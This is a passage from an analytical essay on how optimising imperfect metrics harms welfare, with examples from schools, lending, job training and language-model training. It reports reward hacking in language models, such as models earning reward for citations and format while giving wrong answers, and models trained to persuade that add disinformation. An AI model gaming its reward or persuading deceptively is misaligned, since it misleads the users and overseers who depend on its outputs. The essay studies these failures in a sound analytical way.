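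The rule needs no measurement of welfare during training, but it is deliberately cautious, stopping when further optimisation could worsen results for *some* goal within the assumed angle, even if it would still improve them for the actual goal. If the school's metric had been exact, stopping at s = 0.71 would leave welfare at 17.9 when 20 was available. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall but lost on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the angle was small. If the designer assumes too small an angle, the protection can fail entirely. Estimating the angle requires some independent judgement of the true reward, for instance by experts.

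### Metrics that omit something valuable

The school's metric counts an activity that is worth nothing, but many metrics instead leave out something that is worth a lot. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the world has several valuable features, only some of which the metric covers. Maximising such a metric drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources still used on those features could raise the metric instead.

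Neth gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Welfare is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. Welfare is highest, at 6.64, with about 3.32 of each. A designer who can measure only happiness, and maximises it, ends up with 4.25 of it and no beauty, for a welfare of 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the designer started with 3 of each, but a rise from 4 if they started with 2 of each, in which case optimising the crude metric was better than doing nothing.

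Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under a certain mathematical condition, welfare can fall below any given level. Neth objects that the theorem guarantees a large loss only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and in the example beauty cannot fall below zero. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any measure of welfare with a worst possible value, even though maximising a metric can clearly do harm when welfare has a lower limit.

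He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best achievable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the metric then never gives the best outcome, though it may still be an improvement. *Actual Balance*, which is more demanding, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and reducing it to that minimum would make things worse than they are now, whatever happened to the other features. Maximising the metric then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would.

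A designer can test for Actual Balance without collecting any data. A university that rewards the number of publications, for instance, can ask whether any number of papers would make up for none of them being significant. If not, there is a point beyond which the reward does damage. The model cannot locate that point, because it describes only where optimisation ends, so welfare might fall from the very start.

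### Over-optimisation of a learned score

Language models provide the most careful measurements of such a path. Developers often train them with a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how far a language model can be optimised for that score before people would like its answers less. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised against the smaller models and recorded how the gold score changed.

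They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. They measured the distance from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which reflects how much the probabilities of different answers have shifted, and called its square root d. The gold score R followed these curves:

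best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means a faster gain, and a larger β means an earlier fall. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at about the best of 150 answers, and the whole gain is lost at the best of 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

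One question in their data is the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the small reward model scored a sponge highest. Out of 100, its top answer was a tornado, which the gold model scored below the original average. Out of 30,000, its top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge. The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions, so a designer who checks a few examples by hand could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

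Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the fall came later and was gentler. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A language model of 6 billion parameters gained less than one of 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues attribute α partly to ordinary noise (a regressional failure, in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms) and β mostly to answers unlike any the reward model had learned from (an extremal failure). Ordinary noise could not have caused the fall on its own, because it only makes welfare rise more slowly than the metric.

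The study leaves out two things that matter in practice. The gold model stands in for what people choose, which may differ from what is good for them. The language models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold once models are able to do this.

### What holds for current models

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgement of the answers in place of the gold score.

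Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, newer reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken at face value, this rule means that a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain.

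The theory of Aouad and colleagues also implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer who sets the limit lower misses improvements that the data could support, while setting it higher risks a loss with no further gain. The theory doesn't determine the level of the limit, which depends on how much a comparison on one question reveals about others. Its fit is excellent when the labels contain no errors, but with realistic noise and the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fits slightly better. They tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of existing answers, so the rule still needs testing on models that change through training, and with human judges.

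A fall is still a practical problem in recent training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on a model that learned to answer questions by searching for information. While its training score stood at about 0.50, its share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions dropped from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The model could earn points for searching, citing sources and using the right format even when its answer was wrong. Allowing longer answers did not help, because the fault was in the reward.

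The fall can also begin very early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained on legal reasoning fell from 50 per cent after 15 training steps to 44 per cent after 30 and 33 per cent after 45, while its training score improved. Those figures come from only 84 questions, but accuracy also fell in a larger test of 320 questions at the end of training. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

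When the same system is optimised, other measures of quality can level off or fall, depending on the metric used. *MEND* (2026) trained one image generator on two different scores. With PickScore, a model of which picture people prefer, the scores from other evaluators improved greatly in the first 50 updates and only slightly in the next 150. With a score for aesthetic quality, the training score rose from 5.2 to 9.7, while the scores from every other evaluator collapsed. The evaluators are automated, so the effect on viewers is uncertain, but the contrast is hard to explain by anything except the choice of metric.

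The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured is therefore one of several possible shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes four that Khalaf and colleagues identified in 2025: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by improvement. An inaccurate metric may cause no fall, for instance if it scores every answer too high by the same amount.

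Developers can postpone the peak by collecting fresh human judgements and retraining the reward model during the run. Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds should add βd log k to the final score, if α and β stay the same from round to round. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

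### Locating the turning point

In some cases, a designer can estimate how hard a metric can be pushed before offering any reward. If gaming uses the same hours, money or attention as improvement, welfare is likely to fall once that resource runs out, and the designer can calculate when from the school's capacity and the burden of each activity. A developer who has already measured the curve for one reward model can forecast it reasonably well for a larger one trained in the same way. If the limit on the angle is trustworthy, the stopping rule gives a safe point, though it may be earlier than necessary.

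The tail of the gap is much harder to know in advance, because almost all the data from mild selection is about ordinary errors, not the rare, extreme ones that matter under stronger selection. For example, a trial with 1,000 schools contains on average one from the top 0.1 per cent, so it could not show that the power-law metric gets worse beyond that point.

For the rest, the designer has to raise the pressure gradually and measure welfare at each step. Neth recommends a version that requires knowing only whether welfare is rising or falling. When welfare starts to fall, the designer stops, looks for a better metric and begins again. In the school example, raising s from 0.2 to 1 in steps of 0.2 would give a welfare of 1.8, 3.6, 5.4, 6.3 and 6.0. Welfare first falls at the last step, by only 0.3.

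A fall this small is hard to detect. If measured welfare varies between schools with a standard deviation of 3, the designer needs about 800 schools at each step for a difference of 0.3 to be twice its standard error. Larger steps produce larger falls, which can be detected with far fewer schools but do more harm to the pupils in them.

The turning point can also move after the designer has found it. Suppose the designer sets the reward strength at s = 0.71 and staff then start changing pupils' answers, as in the earlier example. Three activities now share the same 5 units of capacity, so staff run out of hours at s = 0.42. If the reward strength stays at 0.71, the score rises from 17.9 to 21.4, but welfare drops from 6.43 to 2.86.

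## Allowing for competition between participants

So far, each school's reward has depended only on its own score, but many real rewards depend on how participants' scores compare. A league table has one first place, and an AI developer's model reaches the top of a leaderboard only by outscoring the others. When one participant games such a metric, the others need a higher score to win.

Suppose two schools compete for a grant worth 30 units of effort. The school with the higher score receives it, and they split it if they tie. Both schools do 3 units of teaching, which takes each of them 4.5 units of effort, and each can add 4 units of drilling, which takes 8 more. The table shows what each school receives minus its effort.

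| | B does not drill | B drills |
|---|---|---|
| A does not drill | A: 10.5, B: 10.5 | A: −4.5, B: 17.5 |
| A drills | A: 17.5, B: −4.5 | A: 2.5, B: 2.5 |

Each school gains 7 by drilling, whatever the other does. Both therefore drill and end up with 2.5 each, instead of the 10.5 each would have if neither drilled. They still tie and split the grant, so drilling gives neither an advantage. Economists call this a collective-action problem. A promise not to drill would not solve it unless each school could check on the other, because either would gain 7 by breaking the promise.

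The pupils learn the same amount in all four cases. When both schools drill, each score is 16 points too high and the schools together waste 16 units of effort. If only one school drills, the other is left with −4.5, so it would do better not to compete at all. If the honest schools leave, the designer will see only schools that drill and may conclude that every school does.

Now suppose the designer instead pays 15 to any school that scores at least 9. Each school can earn this by teaching 3 units, and adding drilling on top would cost 8 and bring in nothing. What B does no longer matters to A. (Rewarding rank has an advantage of its own, which is that an unusually hard test affects all schools alike.)

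The absolute standard stops schools competing to outscore each other, but a school's score can still differ from its pupils' welfare. If a school can also cut back on teaching, the easiest way to score 9 is the mix of teaching and drilling from the earlier example, which gives its pupils 3.24 units of welfare instead of 9.

The race also returns if the designer moves the standard in response to the scores. Suppose schools have been scoring 25 by drilling, and the designer makes 25 the new standard. A school that only teaches would need 8.3 units of teaching to reach it, which takes 34.7 in effort for a reward of 15. A school that drills can reach it with 12.5 in effort, which leaves a net gain of 2.5, as in the contest.

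### The cost of guarding against gaming

A designer may reasonably raise the standard to keep out people who have gamed the metric. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) examines how this affects everyone else. Applicants in the paper do not compete for a limited number of places, but gaming by some still raises the standard for all.

Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose honest credit score is at least 50 out of 100. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more reliable, for instance by opening extra credit lines. Each point costs them 5 per cent of what the loan is worth to them, so nobody would raise their score by more than 20 points. If the lender sets the threshold at 50, everyone with an honest score above 30 can qualify.

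The lender can restore accuracy by raising the threshold to 70, which only people with an honest score of at least 50 can afford to reach. But an applicant with an honest score of 60 then has to spend half the value of the loan on gaming to get the approval they already deserved, and one with a score of 50 has to spend all of it.

Milli and colleagues define the *social burden* as the average cost deserving applicants would have to bear to be accepted. If the honest scores of deserving applicants are spread evenly between 50 and 100, the higher threshold raises the burden from zero to 20 per cent of the loan's value. They prove that improving on the ordinary threshold's accuracy always increases the burden, as long as a more promising profile always costs more to reach. They recommend choosing a threshold between the two extremes, depending on the setting. *Strategic Classification Made Practical*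 (2021) offers a training method that lets the designer control this trade-off.

The burden is heavier for groups whose deserving members start with lower scores or pay more to raise them. If each point costs a second group twice as much as it costs the first, the burden at a threshold of 60 is 5 per cent for the first group and 10 per cent for the second. At a threshold of 70 it is 20 per cent and 40 per cent, so the lender's caution has widened the gap between the groups from 5 to 20 percentage points.

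Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 American credit scores. In these data, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. The researchers then calculated the effect of raising the threshold, using assumed costs for each point added to a score. The gap in burden widened at every cost they tried.

Unequal costs also lead to wrong decisions. In the example, members of the first group can inflate their scores by up to 20 points and members of the second by only 10. A threshold of 70 shuts out deserving members of the second group with honest scores between 50 and 60. A threshold of 60 lets in undeserving members of the first group with honest scores between 40 and 50, and any threshold in between causes some of both errors. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, show that this pattern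 arises whenever one group's costs are higher and the designer must use the same rule for both.

Hu and colleagues found cases where subsidising the disadvantaged group leaves both groups worse off. Suppose the lender has chosen a threshold of 60 because it would rather make some bad loans than lose good customers. It then halves the second group's cost per point. Everyone can now buy 20 points, so the lender raises the threshold to 70 and makes no errors. A member of the second group with an honest score of 65, who used to pass without any effort, now has to spend 25 per cent of the loan's value. One with a score of 50 spends as much as before. Only the lender is better off. Hu and colleagues report that in many such cases all parties would have preferred a world in which nobody could manipulate their features.

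### How gaming spreads when nobody decides to game

The two schools in the contest choose to drill, but selection can produce the same result even if no school changes its methods. Suppose 20 of 100 schools drill out of habit and therefore score in the top half. Each year the ten lowest-scoring schools close, and ten new ones copy the methods of schools picked at random from the top half. In the first year, four of the new schools will on average copy a school that drills. About half the schools will drill after five years, and almost all after ten.

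Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated this process together with participants' choices of effort. The model is meant for cases such as scientists competing on publications and hospitals competing on patient numbers. Each of the 100 participants has a level of talent and a set of methods, which point in a direction somewhere between the metric and the goal. The angle between the metric and the goal plays the same role as θ did earlier.

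In each round, participants adjust their effort, partly because they care about the goal and partly to stay above the score that separates winners from losers. Some losers then drop out permanently. A newcomer replaces each of them, copying a winner's methods with a small random change. In the main version, participants choose only how hard to work, so any drift in methods comes from selection.

His basic example puts the metric and the goal 45 degrees apart. A participant who aims entirely at the goal then needs 1.41 times as much effort to match the score of one who aims entirely at the metric. The burden grows with the square of effort, so it is twice as large.

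When competition is mild, goal-oriented participants work harder to keep up and make especially large contributions to the goal. When only the top tenth are safe, many of them, including talented ones, can no longer keep up and reduce their effort. Some of the losers then contribute more to the goal than many of the winners, so the metric is less informative as well as inflated. Overall effort is highest when competition is moderate.

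Laboratory experiments on contests have found similar patterns of effort, which supports that part of the model. Braganza relies on examples such as unreproducible research as evidence for the long-run drift, and acknowledges that a study of this kind is hard to interpret on its own.

The drift in the model has a limit, despite the word "inevitable" in the paper's title. It settles at a level that depends on how much of the goal the metric captures and how much participants care about the goal for its own sake. More intense competition mainly makes the system reach that level sooner. Easing the competition may therefore only delay the drift, whereas participants who cared more about the goal would reduce its eventual level. But Braganza counts as part of the goal only what participants know about, so caring about the goal cannot stop them from causing harm they are unaware of.

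### Clickbait and quality

It would be natural to expect the best work to involve the least gaming. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, found the opposite in a model of an online platform that recommends whatever gets the most engagement, such as clicks or watch time. Creators choose how much quality and how much clickbait to put into their content. Both increase engagement, but clickbait does so more cheaply. Users like quality, dislike clickbait and ignore anything that would leave them worse off than doing something else. In a simple case,

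engagement = quality + clickbait

user's benefit = 1 + quality − clickbait

A creator who offers no quality can use up to 1 unit of clickbait before users turn away. Each further unit requires another unit of quality. Creators who want to win therefore increase both together, and the highest-quality content also has the most clickbait.

Suppose two creators compete, and a recommendation adds 1 to a creator's payoff, each unit of quality subtracts 1 and clickbait subtracts nothing. The model then gives these averages for the item a user sees.

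| The platform recommends | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the most engaging item | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| an item at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the highest-quality item | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Ranking by engagement produces as much quality as ranking by quality itself, and the more engaging item is always the higher-quality one. But users gain nothing, because creators add clickbait until it cancels out the benefit.

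Immorlica and colleagues prove that if users are all alike and would get some benefit even from content made without effort, they do worse under engagement ranking than under random recommendations. If there are two kinds of users who differ in their tolerance for clickbait, users can do better or worse under engagement ranking than under random recommendations. If there are many clearly distinct kinds, each creator targets one of them and has less reason to invest in quality. The platform might then get more engagement by ranking on quality, if it could measure quality.

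Quality is a poor substitute for welfare in this example, because making clickbait more expensive lowers quality but leaves users slightly better off. If each unit of clickbait costs creators 0.5, the average quality that users see falls from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators still need clickbait to win and have less left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality falls in this way whenever users are alike. In the example, users' average benefit still rises from 0 to 0.08, because some items now contain too little clickbait to cancel out their benefit.

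They looked for the link between gaming and quality in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, using the apparent anger of a tweet's author as a measure of gaming and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the feed ranked by engagement and 0.09 in the chronological feed. But likes are a form of engagement, so angry tweets may get more of them without being any better.

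### Language models trained to win an audience

Companies and campaigns can now train a language model to compete for customers or votes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how such training affects honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to remain truthful.

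For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, each of whom chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the messages that the majority chose. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience would think of each message. They then had GPT-4o look for problems in messages about 1,024 new items per task. The table shows the results of the second version, with win rates measured against the model before training.

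| Task and problem | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: messages with the problem | Llama: win rate | Llama: messages with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
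| Social media: encouraging harm | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Problems became more common in nine of the ten cases. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training. El and Zou describe the gains as higher sales, vote share and engagement, but the figures are shares of simulated choices. Their abstract also combines results from different models and training methods. Its largest figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, corresponds to an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent in the share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation.

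False claims can explain only a small part of Llama's improvement in sales. Its win rate rose by 5.9 percentage points, while misrepresentation rose by 0.3 points, which is within the variation between repeated checks. Most of the additional wins must have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag. We do not know whether those pitches informed buyers better or merely sounded better.

A win rate is also relative, so if two rival sellers both trained their models this way, they would on average return to 50 per cent, like the two schools that both drill. Their customers would still face whatever false claims the training had added.

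The simulated audience is the main weakness of the experiment. El and Zou checked the sales result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. This supports the gain in persuasiveness but gives little evidence of how buyers would react if they discovered that a claim was false. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and may penalise fabrications.

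The harm also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by characteristics such as age, education and income, the trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again increased, by an average of 18 and 19 per cent. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

### Why people keep using a metric they distrust

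People may keep using a metric even when they know it is flawed. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about the leaderboards that rank language models. All eight were sceptical of the rankings, and seven knew that developers can tune a model to a fixed benchmark. They still treated the rankings as "weak priors", or rough hints for narrowing down which models to try.

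The pressure to use leaderboards differed by field. All three researchers in natural language processing said reviewers expect a comparison with the top-ranked models. Those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy research reported no such expectation. One participant recalled reviewers asking why a study did not use a larger model, which the researcher could not afford to run.

The study had only eight participants, so it cannot show how common any of this is. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards, and seven chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations, so "use" was often slight. But the contrast between fields suggests why individual distrust changes so little. A researcher in natural language processing who leaves out the comparison risks rejection, however good their reasons, and a reviewer who stops asking for it loses a reference point that other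 papers share. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore see the value of leaderboards more in coordination than in accuracy.

They did not interview the developers whose models appear on leaderboards, but those developers probably face a similar choice. A developer that withdrew from a leaderboard alone would lose publicity to its rivals, and one that stopped tuning its models to the benchmark would drop in the ranking. A conference could change the incentive for all its authors at once by telling reviewers not to demand the comparison.

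## Checking the metric against a measure nobody is rewarded for

The researchers who treated leaderboards as weak priors didn't know how inaccurate the leaderboards were. A designer can find out how inaccurate a metric is by comparing it with an *unrewarded measure*, a second measurement of the same welfare on which no reward depends. Participants gain nothing by raising it, so they have little reason to game it. If the metric rises much faster than the unrewarded measure, part of the rise probably doesn't reflect an improvement in welfare.

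The comparison has four steps.

1. Choose an unrewarded measure that improvement would raise and gaming would not. The designer, not the participants, should select who takes it.
2. Convert both measures to the same scale.
3. Compare how much each has changed over the same period and for the same population.
4. Rule out innocent causes for any difference.

For the second step, researchers usually divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation of individual scores, which gives an *effect size*. Pass rates are easier to understand but can mislead. Suppose pupils improve by 0.2 standard deviations on two tests. If the first test's pass mark is at the average, its pass rate rises from 50 to 58 per cent. If the second's is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, its pass rate rises only from 6.7 to 9.7 per cent. The gain looks more than twice as large on the first test, although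 pupils improved equally on both.

In the two-activity example, suppose a school at first teaches 3 units and does no drilling, so both measures equal 9. If the metric later rises to 25 while the unrewarded measure stays at 9, the school has added 4 units of drilling and its pupils have lost nothing. If the metric instead rises to 18 and the unrewarded measure falls to 6, drilling has replaced some of the teaching. This comparison does not give the Price of Gaming, because even if the unrewarded measure rises, gaming may have kept it from rising further.

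| Innocent cause | How the trends can differ without gaming | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Pupils improved at something only the metric covers | Whether the gain also appears on a third test |
| Population | Weaker pupils missed one of the tests or repeated a year | Who took each test in each year |
| Difficulty | One test became easier, or the best pupils reached its maximum score | Results on questions repeated from earlier years, and the share of pupils near the maximum |
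| Luck | The designer looked only at the highest scorers | The same participants' results on new questions |

### Test scores in Kentucky and Texas

In the 1990s, Kentucky promised schools money for better results on a new state test. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported that by the end of 1997 scores had risen in every subject, most of all in reading and mathematics. But teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

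The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) was the natural unrewarded measure because it is a federal test that samples pupils across the country and has no consequences for their schools. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined how much of Kentucky's improvement was real. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and hardly changed on the NAEP. In early 1998, Education Week reported that a study for the state's lawmakers had recommended changes that would make teachers wait at least two more years for their rewards.

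Texas attached even higher stakes to its test. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected evaluations of teachers and principals and sometimes their pay. The gains were so large that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with the state's NAEP results. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the racial group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the NAEP. For comparison, teaching children in small classes raised third-grade reading scores in Tennessee by about 0.25.

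Fourth-graders across the country improved on the NAEP by about as much as those in Texas, so even the smaller gain may owe nothing to the state's rewards. Fourth-grade mathematics was different. Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on the NAEP, well above the national trend, which suggests that some of the improvement there was real. The state test still showed much larger gains. (The mathematics comparison is looser, because the NAEP figures cover 1992 to 1996 and the state's cover 1994 to 1998.)

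The gap between white and black pupils shrank quickly on the state test but grew slightly on the NAEP. By 1998 it was about half as wide on the state test as on the NAEP. An official who looked only at the state test would have thought the policy was helping black pupils to catch up.

Klein and colleagues considered several innocent explanations for the larger gains on the state test. The tests may cover different skills, but that alone could explain the reading results only if the NAEP captured less than half of what white pupils had learned, and an even smaller share of what black and Hispanic pupils had learned. Pupils may not try as hard on a test without consequences, but this would lower scores every year and should not affect the trend. Texas also excluded more pupils with disabilities over time, and more of its pupils dropped out or repeated a year, which would inflate even the modest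 NAEP gains. Some pupils scored close to the maximum on the state test, which might explain part of the shrinking racial gap, but it would have made the state's overall gains look smaller.

Klein and colleagues say they do not know what caused the difference, but consider narrow test preparation a plausible explanation. Texas published the questions after each test, and the next year's questions looked much the same. Teachers in low-scoring schools, which had more poor and minority pupils, also reported more test preparation. That would fit the shrinking gap on the state test.

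An unrewarded measure loses much of its value if participants choose who is measured. Texas ran its own comparison in 1999, using a commercial test with national norms, and its pupils scored slightly above the national sample in most subjects. But each school picked the classes and pupils that took part, and the state did not report their scores on the state test, so nobody could tell whether they were typical.

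### Whether the scores still pick out the better schools

A comparison of statewide trends measures how much the scores have inflated but not whether they still rank schools correctly. Klein and colleagues also had some evidence on the ranking. In spring 1997, about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools took the state test and, a few weeks later, three tests that had no consequences. The table gives some of the correlations, first between individual pupils' results and then between school averages.

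| Measures compared | Pupils | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded mathematics and unrewarded multiple-choice science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State mathematics and unrewarded mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State mathematics and state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Unrewarded mathematics and share of pupils on subsidised lunches | −0.10 | −0.72 |
| State mathematics and share of pupils on subsidised lunches | −0.08 | 0.13 |

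Averaging scores over a school normally reduces the effect of luck and strengthens correlations, as it did between the unrewarded tests. But the correlation between the state mathematics test and the unrewarded one disappeared when scores were averaged by school. State officials could therefore learn almost nothing about a school from its state scores, though parents could still learn something about their child. This pattern could arise if some schools drilled pupils more than others. If a school's drilling raises all its pupils' scores by a similar amount, their order within the school stays the same, but schools that drill more overtake schools that teach better.

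Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions because the schools came from one part of the state and did not represent the whole. There were also only 20 schools, so a measured correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. That range is below what one would expect from the unrewarded tests, but it doesn't rule out a moderate relationship.

### Testing whether the reward weakened the association

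A metric may correlate poorly with welfare because rewarding it distorted behaviour, or because it was a poor measure from the start. To distinguish the two, Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, propose estimating the correlation between a measure and the organisation's true goal before and after the organisation starts rewarding the measure. If the correlation falls, they infer gaming. Researchers can use this test without observing the gaming itself, which participants usually hide.

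Suppose three schools teach 2, 3 and 4 units, producing welfare of 6, 9 and 12. Before scores are rewarded, none of the schools drills, so their scores are also 6, 9 and 12 and the correlation between score and welfare is 1. After scores are rewarded, the schools teach as before but add 4, 1 and 3 units of drilling, each of which raises the score by 4 points without changing welfare. Their scores become 22, 13 and 24, and the correlation falls to 0.17.

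The test works here because the schools drill different amounts. If they had all drilled the same amount, or in proportion to their teaching as in the earlier example, the correlation would still be 1. The test can therefore miss inflation that a comparison of trends would catch, so a designer who has the data should do both.

This check can also give a false alarm, because the correlation between the two measures can fall without any gaming. The earlier correlation may have been strong by chance, as may have happened with Goodhart's measures of money. Honest participants may have bunched together near the top of the scale, or a recession may have changed who finds work. Comparing the metric with similar measures that were never rewarded, or with participants who were not offered the reward, helps to distinguish these causes from gaming.

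Courty and Marschke applied the test to the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), an American programme that trained disadvantaged people through more than 600 local agencies. Agencies with good results received larger budgets. At first, many of the measures recorded whether trainees had a job, and at what wage, on the day they left the programme. The government later switched to measures taken three months after trainees left, which made a before-and-after comparison possible. The published version, *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, reports evidence consistent with distortion.

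Sloof and van Praag (2015), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, describe that support as weak. They applied the same test to Economic Value Added, a measure of profit after the cost of capital, which many American firms began to use in executives' pay in the mid-1990s. They compared how the measure's association with the firm's value changed in firms that adopted it and in firms that did not, to allow for changes in the economy and for differences between the two groups. They conclude that the measure was distorted. However, firms had chosen whether to adopt it, and Sloof and van Praag had to approximate it from published accounts. The test has produced one weak result and one clearer one, which is little evidence for a method meant to be general.

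### Short-run results and long-run benefits in job training

The job-training programme is unusual because researchers could measure something close to welfare. It was meant to raise trainees' earnings above what they would have been without training. A national experiment admitted some applicants at random and turned others away, so researchers could measure the programme's effect by comparing the two groups' later earnings.

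The agencies' metrics did not measure how much training raised earnings. Suppose one applicant would earn 9 dollars an hour without training and 9.50 with it, while another would earn 5 without it and 7 with it. An agency rewarded for wages would score higher by admitting the first, although the second would gain four times as much. Training can also encourage people to continue their education, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later. If earnings are measured when someone leaves the programme, this benefit appears as a failure.

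In *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), Heckman, Heinrich and Smith checked whether the short-run measures predicted the programme's effects. An experiment cannot show the effect on any one person, so they formed 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education and recent employment. They estimated the effect on each subgroup's earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months, then tested whether the effects were larger in subgroups that did better on the agencies' metrics.

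They found "essentially a zero correlation". Of the 32 relationships they estimated, 20 were negative, including 15 of the 16 for women. Among women, the gain from training over 18 months was 578 dollars smaller for each extra dollar of hourly wage on leaving the programme. The best result for the metrics was among men, where having a job three months after leaving was associated with larger gains over 30 months, but even this could easily have been due to chance. In most cases a metric explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in effects.

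Only one of the 32 relationships was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce one or two. Despite the negative signs, the data are therefore better evidence that the metrics were uninformative than that they pointed the wrong way. There was also little to predict, because few of the differences in effect between subgroups were significant, and only 1,147 people had usable data for 30 months.

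Critics had accused agencies of cream skimming, or admitting people who were likely to find a job anyway. Heckman and colleagues found some evidence of this, but concluded that it reduced total earnings only slightly, because the groups an agency might favour gained about as much as the groups it might neglect. It might still have been unfair to the applicants whom agencies passed over. Caseworkers in Corpus Christi, Texas, went against the incentive and favoured applicants with worse prospects, apparently because they wanted to help those most in need.

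Heckman and colleagues also reviewed five earlier studies of training programmes, most of them negative or mixed. In one, on the Job Corps for young people, the centres with the best performance rankings for three years running did not produce systematically larger benefits than those with the worst. In the most favourable study, of a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides, short-run employment and earnings measures did predict the gain in earnings, and measures taken after three or six months predicted it better than those taken on leaving. The trainees all came from similar backgrounds and prepared for the same job, so those who earned more afterwards were more likely to have learned more than to have started with better prospects.

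### New questions for old tests

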